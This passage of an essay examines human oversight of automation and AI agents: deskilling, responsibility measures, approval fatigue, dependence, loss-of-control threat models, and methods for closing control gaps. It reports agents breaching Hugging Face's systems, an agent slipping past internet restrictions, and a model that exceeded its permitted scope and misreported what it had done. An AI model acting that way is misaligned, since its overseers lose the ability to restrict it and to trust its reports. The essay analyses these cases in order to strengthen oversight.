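Even an attentive operator needs the skill to do better than the machine when she takes over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes this skill while making it more important. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which are often the easier ones. The operator keeps the rest, including taking over when something unusual happens. She has to handle the hardest cases without the daily practice that used to prepare her for them.

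Bainbridge also warned that the loss may not show immediately, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, while their successors never have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most investment in training.

Bengio and colleagues report some evidence of this loss from a study of clinicians who had started using AI to help them find tumours. Three months later, their ability to detect tumours without the AI had fallen by about 6%. Other changes over those months might explain the decline, but it was strikingly fast for trained people who had until recently done the work unaided.

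In a study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. This is weaker evidence of lost skill, because the participants rated themselves, and people who dislike hard thinking may be more willing to hand it to a machine.

Losing a skill matters when people are supposed to take over from the machine or judge its work. A clinician who has become worse at finding tumours is also worse at noticing that the AI has missed one. But not every lost skill matters. Few drivers can start a car with a hand crank, and this doesn't make them any less able to steer.

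### How much of the outcome a person determines

A person can have full authority to overrule a machine and still have almost no effect on what happens. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose measuring the person's share in the outcome by how uncertain the outcome would remain if we knew everything the automation had done.

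The measure uses entropy, the standard mathematical measure of uncertainty. If the probability of a yes is *p* and the only alternative is a no, the entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Suppose an aid recommends yes or no and a person makes the final decision. If *Y* is the recommendation and *Z* is the decision, her share is

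share = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*).

The share is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the decision. It is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the decision and 1 if knowing the recommendation does not reduce the uncertainty.

Suppose the aid says yes half the time, and the person follows it except in 2 of every 100 cases, which she picks at random. Her decisions are then also yes half the time, so H(*Z*) is 1. Once the recommendation is known, the only uncertainty left is whether this is one of the cases in which she departs from it. That uncertainty is H(0.02), or

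0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 0.14.

Her share is therefore about 0.14. This is much larger than 2% because rare departures are hard to predict, and the measure counts unpredictability.

It also counts departures that serve no purpose. Suppose the aid is wrong in 2 of every 100 cases, with its mistakes split evenly between wrong yeses and wrong noes.

| How the person treats the aid | Her share | Wrong decisions per 100 |
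|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 0 | 2 |
| Departs from it at random in 2 of 100 cases | 0.14 | about 4 |
| Corrects exactly its mistakes | 0.14 | 0 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 98 |

Someone who corrects every mistake has the same share as someone who nearly doubles the number of mistakes, and someone who tosses a coin has the largest share possible. So the share measures influence rather than good control, and it misses some influence too. The person in the last row changes every decision by reversing every recommendation, but her share is zero because she is perfectly predictable.

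A low share doesn't prove that she has lost the capacity to steer, either. If the aid made no mistakes this year, a careful supervisor who checked every case and agreed every time would have a share of zero, even though she would have caught a mistake.

The measure is more useful for showing what happens when an aid becomes better than the person supervising it. Douer and Meyer model a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets and a person who decides whether to fire. The weapon and the person have separate information, and each has a "sensitivity", meaning how well they can tell targets from non-targets. Douer and Meyer assume that the person is perfectly rational and knows exactly how well the weapon sorts objects. Her share falls below 20% when the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and is close to zero when it is more than three times hers.

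The operator defers to the weapon because it is usually right, not because her attention has lapsed. Deferring is sensible if she wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the human may be there only to satisfy the rule and take the blame.

Her share rises again if she and the weapon's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. For instance, she may consider killing a civilian far worse than the designers assumed. In one of the paper's cases, the weapon's sensitivity is three times hers, and a large enough disagreement raises her share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. This is a good reason to keep a person involved even when the machine is more accurate.

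Because the model leaves out time, it gives the same share to someone who must approve each attack and to someone who must call it off to stop it. But if both are distracted for ten seconds, only the second person's weapon fires.

### More actions than anyone can review

AI agents can also act too often for a person to approve each action. In Baum and colleagues' example, an email agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner needed a minute and a half to check each one properly, 40 messages would take her the whole hour.

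She could look at the totals at the end of the week instead, but Baum and colleagues argue that this comes too late for harms that become visible only as they add up. Suppose half of all meeting requests come from students, and the first six that the agent declines are all from students. If the agent's refusals had nothing to do with who was asking, the chance of this would be 1 in 64, so the owner has good reason to be suspicious, but by then six students have already been refused a meeting.

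Baum and colleagues explain the difficulty using the theory of supervisory control, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed for automated systems. A supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The more work the machine does, the less she can monitor it without losing the benefits of automation.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

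Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when they see trouble. This is plausible, but a turn is an awkward unit because turns can differ in length. If experienced users give the agent tasks that take three times as long, they interrupt less often per minute than beginners do, even if they interrupt 9% of turns. Interruptions also happen for many reasons, with about a third supplying missing technical information or corrections and 17% happening because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

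Among agents that customers run on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. These figures come from a separate set of data and rely on Claude's classification of it. Anthropic notes that people may have reviewed some of the work later, where it could not see them.

A person can be involved in a machine's decisions without paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. This rate alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful person would have approved them too.

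An experiment in the same report avoids this difficulty. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and in each session it swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people catch few dangerous commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Developers protecting their own files might do better, but even if they caught three times as many, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

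Users treated larger questions differently, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented. Some of these rejections were probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people are still willing to think about an agent's proposal when it seems worth the effort. Many small questions seem to wear them out, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off.

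### When switching off costs too much

People can switch the machine off as a last resort, but only if they have another way to get the work done. If they have come to depend on the machine, they may no longer have one.

Suppose a hospital suspects that its scheduling software is pushing urgent patients down the list. It thinks there is a one in five chance that this is happening, and if it is, ten patients a day are being treated too late. The expected harm is therefore two delayed patients a day. In the software's first year, the clerks can still draw up the schedule by hand, and their mistakes would delay one patient a day, so the hospital should switch the software off while it investigates.

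Five years later the clerks have gone, and switching off the software would delay 30 patients a day. The off switch still works, but the hospital should now leave the software running even if it is certain of the fault, because the delays would do more harm than the fault does.

Leaving the software on may be the right decision at that point. If somebody made a mistake, it was probably letting the clerks go without keeping another way to do their work. That decision may have looked harmless because the software was working well at the time.

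Researchers have measured dependence much less than the other causes. They can time a driver who takes over or count the errors a tester misses, but how hard it is to do without a system usually becomes clear only when somebody has to. Heavy use is also easy to mistake for dependence. When California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, people who had been using them every day could still travel by other means.

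People partly choose how much they depend on a machine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy to give an agent, so its autonomy need not grow with its abilities. But a developer or hospital that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues note that organisations expect a lasting advantage from adopting early, and that this expectation can pressure them to spend less on safeguards.

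### Whether the loss could be general and lasting

So far, people could usually regain control. A driver can wake up, and a hospital can hire and train new clerks. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for a much worse situation, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Loss of control can be active or passive. It is active when AI systems themselves act in ways that undermine human control. It is passive when people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it for so many decisions, that they no longer control important parts of society.

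Active loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to places where they could do serious damage. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is. Some think it could lead to human extinction. Others think AI will never be capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it leads to loss of control.

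The possibility is worth taking seriously for three reasons. The length of tasks that agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Training doesn't reliably produce the goals that developers intend, as the agent that ignored the coin shows on a small scale. Companies also have commercial reasons to connect agents to important systems early.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could still reply that existing systems could not work independently for the long periods that a loss of control would probably require. That reply is weaker now. In September, an independent scientific panel set up by the UN examined a case in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that a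 misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

The panel defines loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A loss that lasts an afternoon could count under this definition but not under the February one, because people would have regained control without much trouble. People stopped the Hugging Face incident, so it is evidence that the conditions for a loss of control can occur together, but not that the loss would be permanent. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

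A general loss would also require many safeguards to fail together. When a driver stops paying attention, an engineer can still update the car and a regulator can still take it off the road. Because they have different information, they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. This is a good reason to expect most losses of control to stay local, but it becomes weaker if all three come to rely on the same AI systems to detect problems.

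Passive loss of control could happen without a misaligned goal, through causes that researchers have already observed in individuals, such as fading skills and failure to read requests for permission. But a 6% fall in clinicians' ability to find tumours is far less serious than a society losing the ability to govern itself, and Bengio and colleagues call the idea that such effects could add up across society highly speculative. Nobody yet has a good way to measure the total effect. A single hospital can measure its own dependence more easily, by turning off the scheduling software on a quiet Sunday and seeing whether staff can still run the wards.

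## Ways to close a control gap

People can close a control gap by giving an agent more control or by reducing the control it needs. A man who has drunk too much to drive can regain control by waiting until he is sober, or he can walk home, which requires less control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply both strategies to machines and organisations. People can increase a machine's control by making it a moral agent or by giving human operators meaningful control over it. They can reduce the control it needs through safety engineering or social and legal rules.

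### Making the machine a moral agent

If the driverless car were a moral agent, it could respond to moral reasons even in situations its designers never thought of.

Nobody has a proven way to make a machine a moral agent, and doing so might not be enough to close the control gap. A moral agent still needs to see well. If a woman is carrying a mirror and a car mistakes the reflection in it for open road, the car will hit her however much it cares about pedestrians. A moral agent can also choose to do wrong, as a human poisoner does.

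The philosopher Christian List has proposed that society allow powerful artificial agents to operate in high-stakes settings only if they can be held responsible. For machines, he would accept legal representatives who bear the responsibility instead. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that this doesn't address the shortfall in control. Suppose a city licenses an autonomous car on condition that a named director answers for its crashes. A victim's family would know whom to pursue, but the car wouldn't brake any sooner. The director would have a strong reason to order more tests, but the gap would close only when those tests led to repairs.

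### Meaningful human control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recommend meaningful human control for semi-autonomous machines, which still have operators. They treat the machine and its operators as one system that imitates moral control. The operators must understand how the machine works and how they can influence it, and they must be able to step in when it is about to make a mistake.

A driverless car has no operator, so to close the gap its company would have to add one, perhaps someone in a control room who can take over by radio. The car would then no longer be fully autonomous. The operator could help with slow problems, such as when the car stops in front of a row of cones and requests instructions. She would be little use when a pedestrian steps into the road, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 38 metres in 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time reported by Liang and colleagues.

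The same method applies to organisations, where people's roles have to fit together. If the remote operator notices that cars keep misjudging a junction but has no way to tell the engineers, the company has a control gap even though she is doing her job well.

The most obvious repair for a car that misses pedestrians in the dark is to give it better cameras and retrain it. That would improve how well the car imitates moral control, so it belongs to the first strategy, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss only human operators there. They mention re-engineering the machine under the second strategy, as a way to reduce risk. Re-engineering is probably the best place to start for most faults in a car, and that matters more than how it is classified.

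### Safety engineering

Safety engineers surround a machine with proactive barriers, which prevent accidents, and reactive barriers, which limit the damage when an accident happens. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give examples from organisations. A building site can put radio tags in safety helmets so that sensors at the entrance detect who is wearing a helmet, and a company can install backup generators in case the power fails.

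For the driverless car, a speed limiter is a proactive barrier and a soft bonnet is a reactive one. At 25 km/h, a car needs about a quarter of the braking distance it needs at 50 km/h, and it carries a quarter of the energy if it hits someone. A limiter therefore makes the car's mistakes less dangerous, even though it doesn't make the car better at recognising pedestrians.

Barriers work only against dangers that somebody anticipated, and a capable machine may find a way around them. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

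A barrier can also create a new danger. Uber's one-second braking delay, a precaution against false alarms, used up time in which the car could have slowed for the woman in Tempe.

### Social and legal control

The fourth method changes the conditions in which a machine operates. For example, a security company can certify that an online casino protects its customers' data, or an industry can regulate itself. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that, at the extreme, the law can leave the machine's users almost no discretion.

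A city might allow the driverless car only on certain roads, in daylight and in dry weather. If the car's only serious fault is that it can't see pedestrians in the dark, the daylight rule closes the gap without any change to the car.

However, somebody has to make sure the car obeys the rule. If the car does this itself, it needs to recognise dusk and rain and find a safe place to stop when either begins. A rule that removes the need for one ability may therefore require another. Regulators also depend on companies to report faults. A strict rule can also move the danger elsewhere, for instance if people who would have taken a driverless taxi drive home tired instead.

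### Which methods let people steer

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks judge all four methods by whether they make the risk acceptable. The methods differ far more in how much they let people change what the machine does.

| Method | Who can change what the car does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The car, and anyone who can persuade it | During the trip |
| Meaningful human control | An operator | During the trip, if there is enough time |
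| Safety engineering | Anyone who can reach a stop button, but nobody if the barrier is a fixed speed limiter | During the trip, or never |
| Social and legal control | Regulators, courts and voters | Usually after days or months |

A fleet of moral agents might be harder to steer than today's cars. If residents voted to close their street, the cars might refuse to comply because they thought the vote was unfair, and they might even be right. Someone who wants people to keep the final say therefore has a reason to avoid the first method, even if it would make the cars safer.

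Only meaningful human control has steering as its main purpose, but the other methods can support it. The speed limiter gives an operator more room to act, because at 25 km/h the car covers 19 metres while she takes over. With a licence that expires every year, a city has to decide again whether it wants the cars. A permanent licence with the same safety conditions would reduce harm equally well but give the residents much less power.

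### Limits set before deployment

Wood thinks people can control a machine without being able to intervene while it is acting. He thinks soldiers can set limits beforehand that give them control even over weapons they cannot recall. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control requires people only in the policy loop.

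Some of these limits are physical, such as a short range, a small explosive charge or a timer that shuts the weapon down after an hour. Others restrict when and where the weapon is used. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to identify targets. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working.

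Users can also decide what the weapon must detect before it attacks, for example by requiring all its sensors to agree. Suppose each of three sensors mistakes a bulldozer for a tank 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would make this mistake only once in 1,000 cases. But a bulldozer is large, loud and heavy, like a tank, so if one sensor mistakes it for a tank, the others probably will too. Requiring agreement also means the weapon will recognise fewer real tanks. If each sensor recognises a real tank 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will agree on only about 73% of tanks.

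Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if its user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and uses it to carry out her own decision. A "will-offloading" system does some of the deciding for her. His main example is software that recommends targets to analysts, who may approve whatever it suggests if they trust it more than themselves. An officer can therefore have less control over software that only gives advice than over a weapon she can't recall. Wood adds that good design and training can help people use such software without giving up their own judgement.

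The distinction between extending and offloading one's will seems to depend mainly on how people use a machine. An officer extends her will if she chooses where and when to launch a weapon, but offloads it if she lets planning software choose.

Extending someone's will also doesn't close a control gap by itself. A soldier might know that his weapon could hit a bulldozer, take some precautions and launch it anyway. Wood says he keeps meaningful control over the weapon even if it does hit one. Whether he should have launched it depends on how likely it was to hit a bulldozer and what was at stake. The limits close the gap only if they make the remaining risk acceptable.

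Limits like these work best over short periods. Little can change around a weapon that shuts down after an hour, but driverless cars run for years. Even if a company set the area, hours and weather conditions for its cars every morning, the settings would be out of date when a water main burst at noon. Wood accepts that precautions must increase as a weapon acts further away or later. He also excludes machines that keep learning after launch, because he assumes that people have ultimate control over the program.

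### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues also want people to do much of the work before a machine acts, but they expect the first set of instructions to be incomplete. Their proposal, "anticipatory oversight", is a cycle in which a person sets the terms, lets an AI agent act, inspects what it did and revises the terms. They illustrate it with the research leader and her email agent.

She begins by writing a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content:

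- **Purposes:** the agent should keep her correspondence moving.
- **Boundaries:** it must not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- **Considerations:** when no rule settles the matter, it should give extra weight to students, even if they ask at short notice.
- **Escalation conditions:** it must consult her before it refuses the same student twice.

The agent then works without asking for approval unless an escalation condition applies. Afterwards, she reviews its actions for patterns. In one version of the example, she has written no rule about manuscripts, and the agent forwards confidential work to half a dozen people, each time for a sensible reason. She could have defended each message on its own, but she objects to them taken together. She may even find that her view of confidentiality is stricter than her institution's, which she had never needed to put into words.

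Baum and colleagues don't think she could avoid this by writing a longer list of rules, because reasons interact in ways that are hard to list in advance. For instance, the agent may normally refuse unsolicited media requests, but not one from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. They want the agenda to record her reasons as well as her rules, so that the agent can handle exceptions and she can see what to change.

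The cycle can fail at four points.

| Failure | Example with the email agent | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda leaves out something important | She forgets to mention that manuscripts are confidential | The group leader |
| Translation: the system doesn't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | She writes that students come first unless a grant is due, but the system drops the exception | The provider of the system |
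| Compliance: the agent doesn't follow the agenda | It has a clear rule against sending manuscripts and sends one anyway | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The log shows that the agent refused six students, but she never reads it | The group leader, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's strict moral answerability here. If a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen, the group leader is not to blame but still has to answer to the draft's author.

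Inspection is probably the hardest part to keep up. The agent handles 40 messages an hour, or 1,600 in a 40-hour week, and she could check a random 80 of them in two hours. If the agent mishandles 2% of messages, her sample still has about a one in five chance of containing no mistakes. If the agent makes one disastrous mistake, she has only a 5% chance of seeing it. Inspection can reveal common patterns, but she needs firm boundaries and escalation conditions to prevent rare disasters.

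The group leader also needs accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tested working AI agents and catalogued 11 kinds of failure, including agents reporting that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. If the email agent does this, she may read every entry in the log and still not know what happened.

Baum and colleagues accept that people could follow the procedure just for show, with a neat agenda and regular reviews that change nothing. They also limit their account to cases with one person in charge. A driverless car acts for a company, its passengers and in some respects the city, and they may disagree about what it should do. Someone would have to decide whose agenda counts before anyone could check the car's record against it.

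### Giving operators grounds to contest a decision

Anticipatory oversight still relies on a person to step in when the agent refers a decision to her. Wood worries that someone who sees a machine's recommendation first will find it hard to judge the case independently. He mentions work by Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman as a possible design response.

In 2022, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp considered people who have to act on a system's output without being able to check it, such as employers who use automatic scores for job applicants. They proposed that designers supply "defeaters", information that gives the user a reason not to rely on the output. An undercutting defeater suggests that the system is unreliable in this case, while a rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong.

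Suppose recruitment software gives an applicant a low score. A notice that the system has processed very few CVs from her country would be an undercutting defeater. It gives the recruiter a reason to ignore the score, without showing that she is a good candidate. An excellent result on a separate work test would be a rebutting defeater.

In *Design for operator contestability* (2025), Veluwenkamp and Buijsman argue that designers have a duty to give operators this kind of help. Operators also need the authority to act on it and enough time and attention to think about it. If a recruiter has to justify to her manager every departure from the score, she may soon stop looking at the notice.

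An ordinary explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. A defeater shows them where to be suspicious, which saves effort if it is accurate enough. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and its warnings flag 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. The recruiter will see 65 warnings, 16 of them justified. By checking those 65 cases instead of all 1,000, she might correct 16 of the 20 errors. But three quarters of the warnings are false alarms, so she may start to ignore them, and she may trust the four unflagged errors more because there was no warning.

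The warnings also have to come from something that doesn't share the system's weaknesses. If a mirror looks like open road on the driverless car's camera, a second program that uses the same camera will probably make the same error. A radar that detects an object there would provide a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that the road isn't clear. An operator would have no time to act on it at 50 km/h, so the car should slow down when its sensor readings conflict. Contestability is more useful for hiring, benefits or medical decisions, where a person can take ten minutes to review the case.

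### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Baum and colleagues explain that oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The overseer must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it and interpret its output. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system with a button or something similar.

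The Act divides this duty between two kinds of enabler. The provider has to build a system that people can oversee, and the organisation that deploys it has to assign competent people to oversee it. This is close to the duty of moral control, but Article 14 protects people's capacity to steer as well as their safety. A high-risk system that nobody could interrupt would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, even if it were very safe.

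Article 14 requires more than an off switch, because the system must stop "in a safe state". A car that halts in the middle of a motorway would not meet that standard. But Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates them mainly through separate vehicle-approval rules.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

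The Act also excludes purely military systems. States have been discussing autonomous weapons separately at the United Nations, where a group of government experts has been drafting a text. Wood reports that the 2025 version replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states thought the older phrase had become too political. He thinks the underlying idea survived. Under the draft, a weapon's effects must be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use", and people must operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command.

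"Context-appropriate" is a flexible standard that could allow a missile defence system to fire without approval at sea while requiring much closer supervision of a weapon in a city. It also lets states disagree about almost any particular weapon. The 2025 version did not bind anyone because it was a negotiating text.

### An enabler that withheld its machine

A company can also decide not to release a machine, whether or not the law requires it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026) describes such a decision. OpenAI had planned an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could do more complex tasks without human help. It cancelled the release because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which assess whether a model does what people intend.

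Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

A model would undermine anticipatory oversight by exceeding the limits its user has set, or by misreporting its actions, which makes such breaches harder for her to discover.

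Mint reports that the model had improved in another way, by becoming less prone to "model laziness", which is giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting with a difficult task. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks' account, a control gap can widen in this way as a machine improves. The new model could achieve more, so it needed to imitate moral control better, but in these tests it did worse at this.

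OpenAI acted before the public could use the model, as the duty of moral control requires. But the company wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. The comparison with the previous model also shows only that the new one was worse in these respects, not that the previous one was safe enough.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the danger of using it inside the company. Mint notes that many of the publicly known security incidents with AI agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were internal models. A model can act on the outside world as soon as its developers give it tools and an internet connection, so they have to close dangerous control gaps before testing it with them.

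### Can every gap be closed?

Some philosophers think the right response to autonomous machines is not to use them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this position fatalism and attribute it to Sparrow. They reply that fatalists overreact by assuming the risks are bound to be too high. Since there are several ways to close a control gap, they think people can often reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

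This reply doesn't fully answer Sparrow's argument. He objects to autonomous weapons because nobody would be responsible for the deaths they cause, and a weapon that makes very few mistakes could still have that problem. To answer him, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also need their separate argument that responsibility gaps don't exist.

Their reply works better against someone worried about risk, but it shows only that there are methods to try. For a particular machine, all four might fail. Its makers may be unable to improve it, its operators may have too little time, its barriers may not hold, and nobody may be able to enforce the rules. Baum and colleagues think current AI agents probably don't meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight. They conclude that if high-risk agents can't be safe without such oversight, people should postpone using them until they meet those conditions.

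That is a limited form of fatalism, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have good reason to accept it. If they think control gaps must be closed and nobody can close this one, they can't recommend using the machine. A ban is also an extreme case of their fourth method, because a machine that nobody uses needs no control.

A ban on one use of a machine needn't rule out others. A vehicle that can't recognise pedestrians in the dark shouldn't drive through a city at night, but it could still move containers around a fenced port where nobody walks.
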